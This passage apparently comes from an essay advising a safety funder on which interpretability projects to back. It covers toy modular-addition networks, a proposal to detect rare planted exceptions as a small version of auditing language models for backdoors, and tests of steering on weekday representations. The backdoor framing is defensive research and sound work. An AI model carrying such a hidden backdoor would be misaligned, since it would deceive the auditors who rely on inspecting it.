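A safety funder should normally decline the proposal. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* bring the number of papers on the task in 2026 to four, so it doesn't seem to need more researchers. A learning rule that reliably selected better solutions in a language model would interest the funder, so the next grant should pay for testing one there rather than for studying another modulus.

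A more promising task deliberately breaks the symmetry by requiring the network to learn modular addition along with some exceptions. Researchers have already tried random exceptions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* studies networks trained with some corrupted answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) looks at the waves in each neuron's weights. In the trigonometric algorithm, the shift of the output wave should equal the sum of the shifts of the two input waves. This relation largely held even when so many training answers were wrong that the network failed to generalise. An idealised network built from those shifts reached 95.8% accuracy, while the trained network reached only 0.40%.

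The idealised network succeeds partly because its builders supplied the clean waves. But the result is a useful warning that auditors could find most of a correct algorithm inside a network that almost always gives the wrong answer.

A new project should therefore do more than add random errors. Suppose a network adds correctly modulo 113 except on five of the 12,769 pairs. Finding the first exception by testing pairs at random would take about 2,100 attempts on average. The researchers could check whether a method that reads the weights finds one with less computation, and they would know exactly how well the method did. This is a small version of the search for a backdoor, so the obvious next step is to try the method on a language model with a planted backdoor. The project deserves a few months of funding, and more only if the method beats random testing on the toy task.

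The best candidate is a toy task designed to explain something already observed in a language model. One example is the abrupt switching that Gupta and colleagues found when they moved the representation of a weekday around its circle. If other concepts behave this way, an auditor who steers a model and sees no effect can't tell whether the representation is irrelevant or the steering was too weak. To study this, researchers could train a narrow network on several cyclic groups at once and vary the training until it shows similar switches.

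With enough adjustments, the researchers could probably make a toy match the weekdays whether or not it had the right mechanism. They should therefore fit the toy to the weekdays only, record where it predicts the switches between months, and then test the language model. They should also compare the toy's prediction with a simple rule, such as a switch halfway between neighbouring months. The same grant should pay for the toy and the language model tests, so that nobody can put off the comparison. If the toy does no better than the simple rule, the researchers should drop it and study steering in the language model directly.
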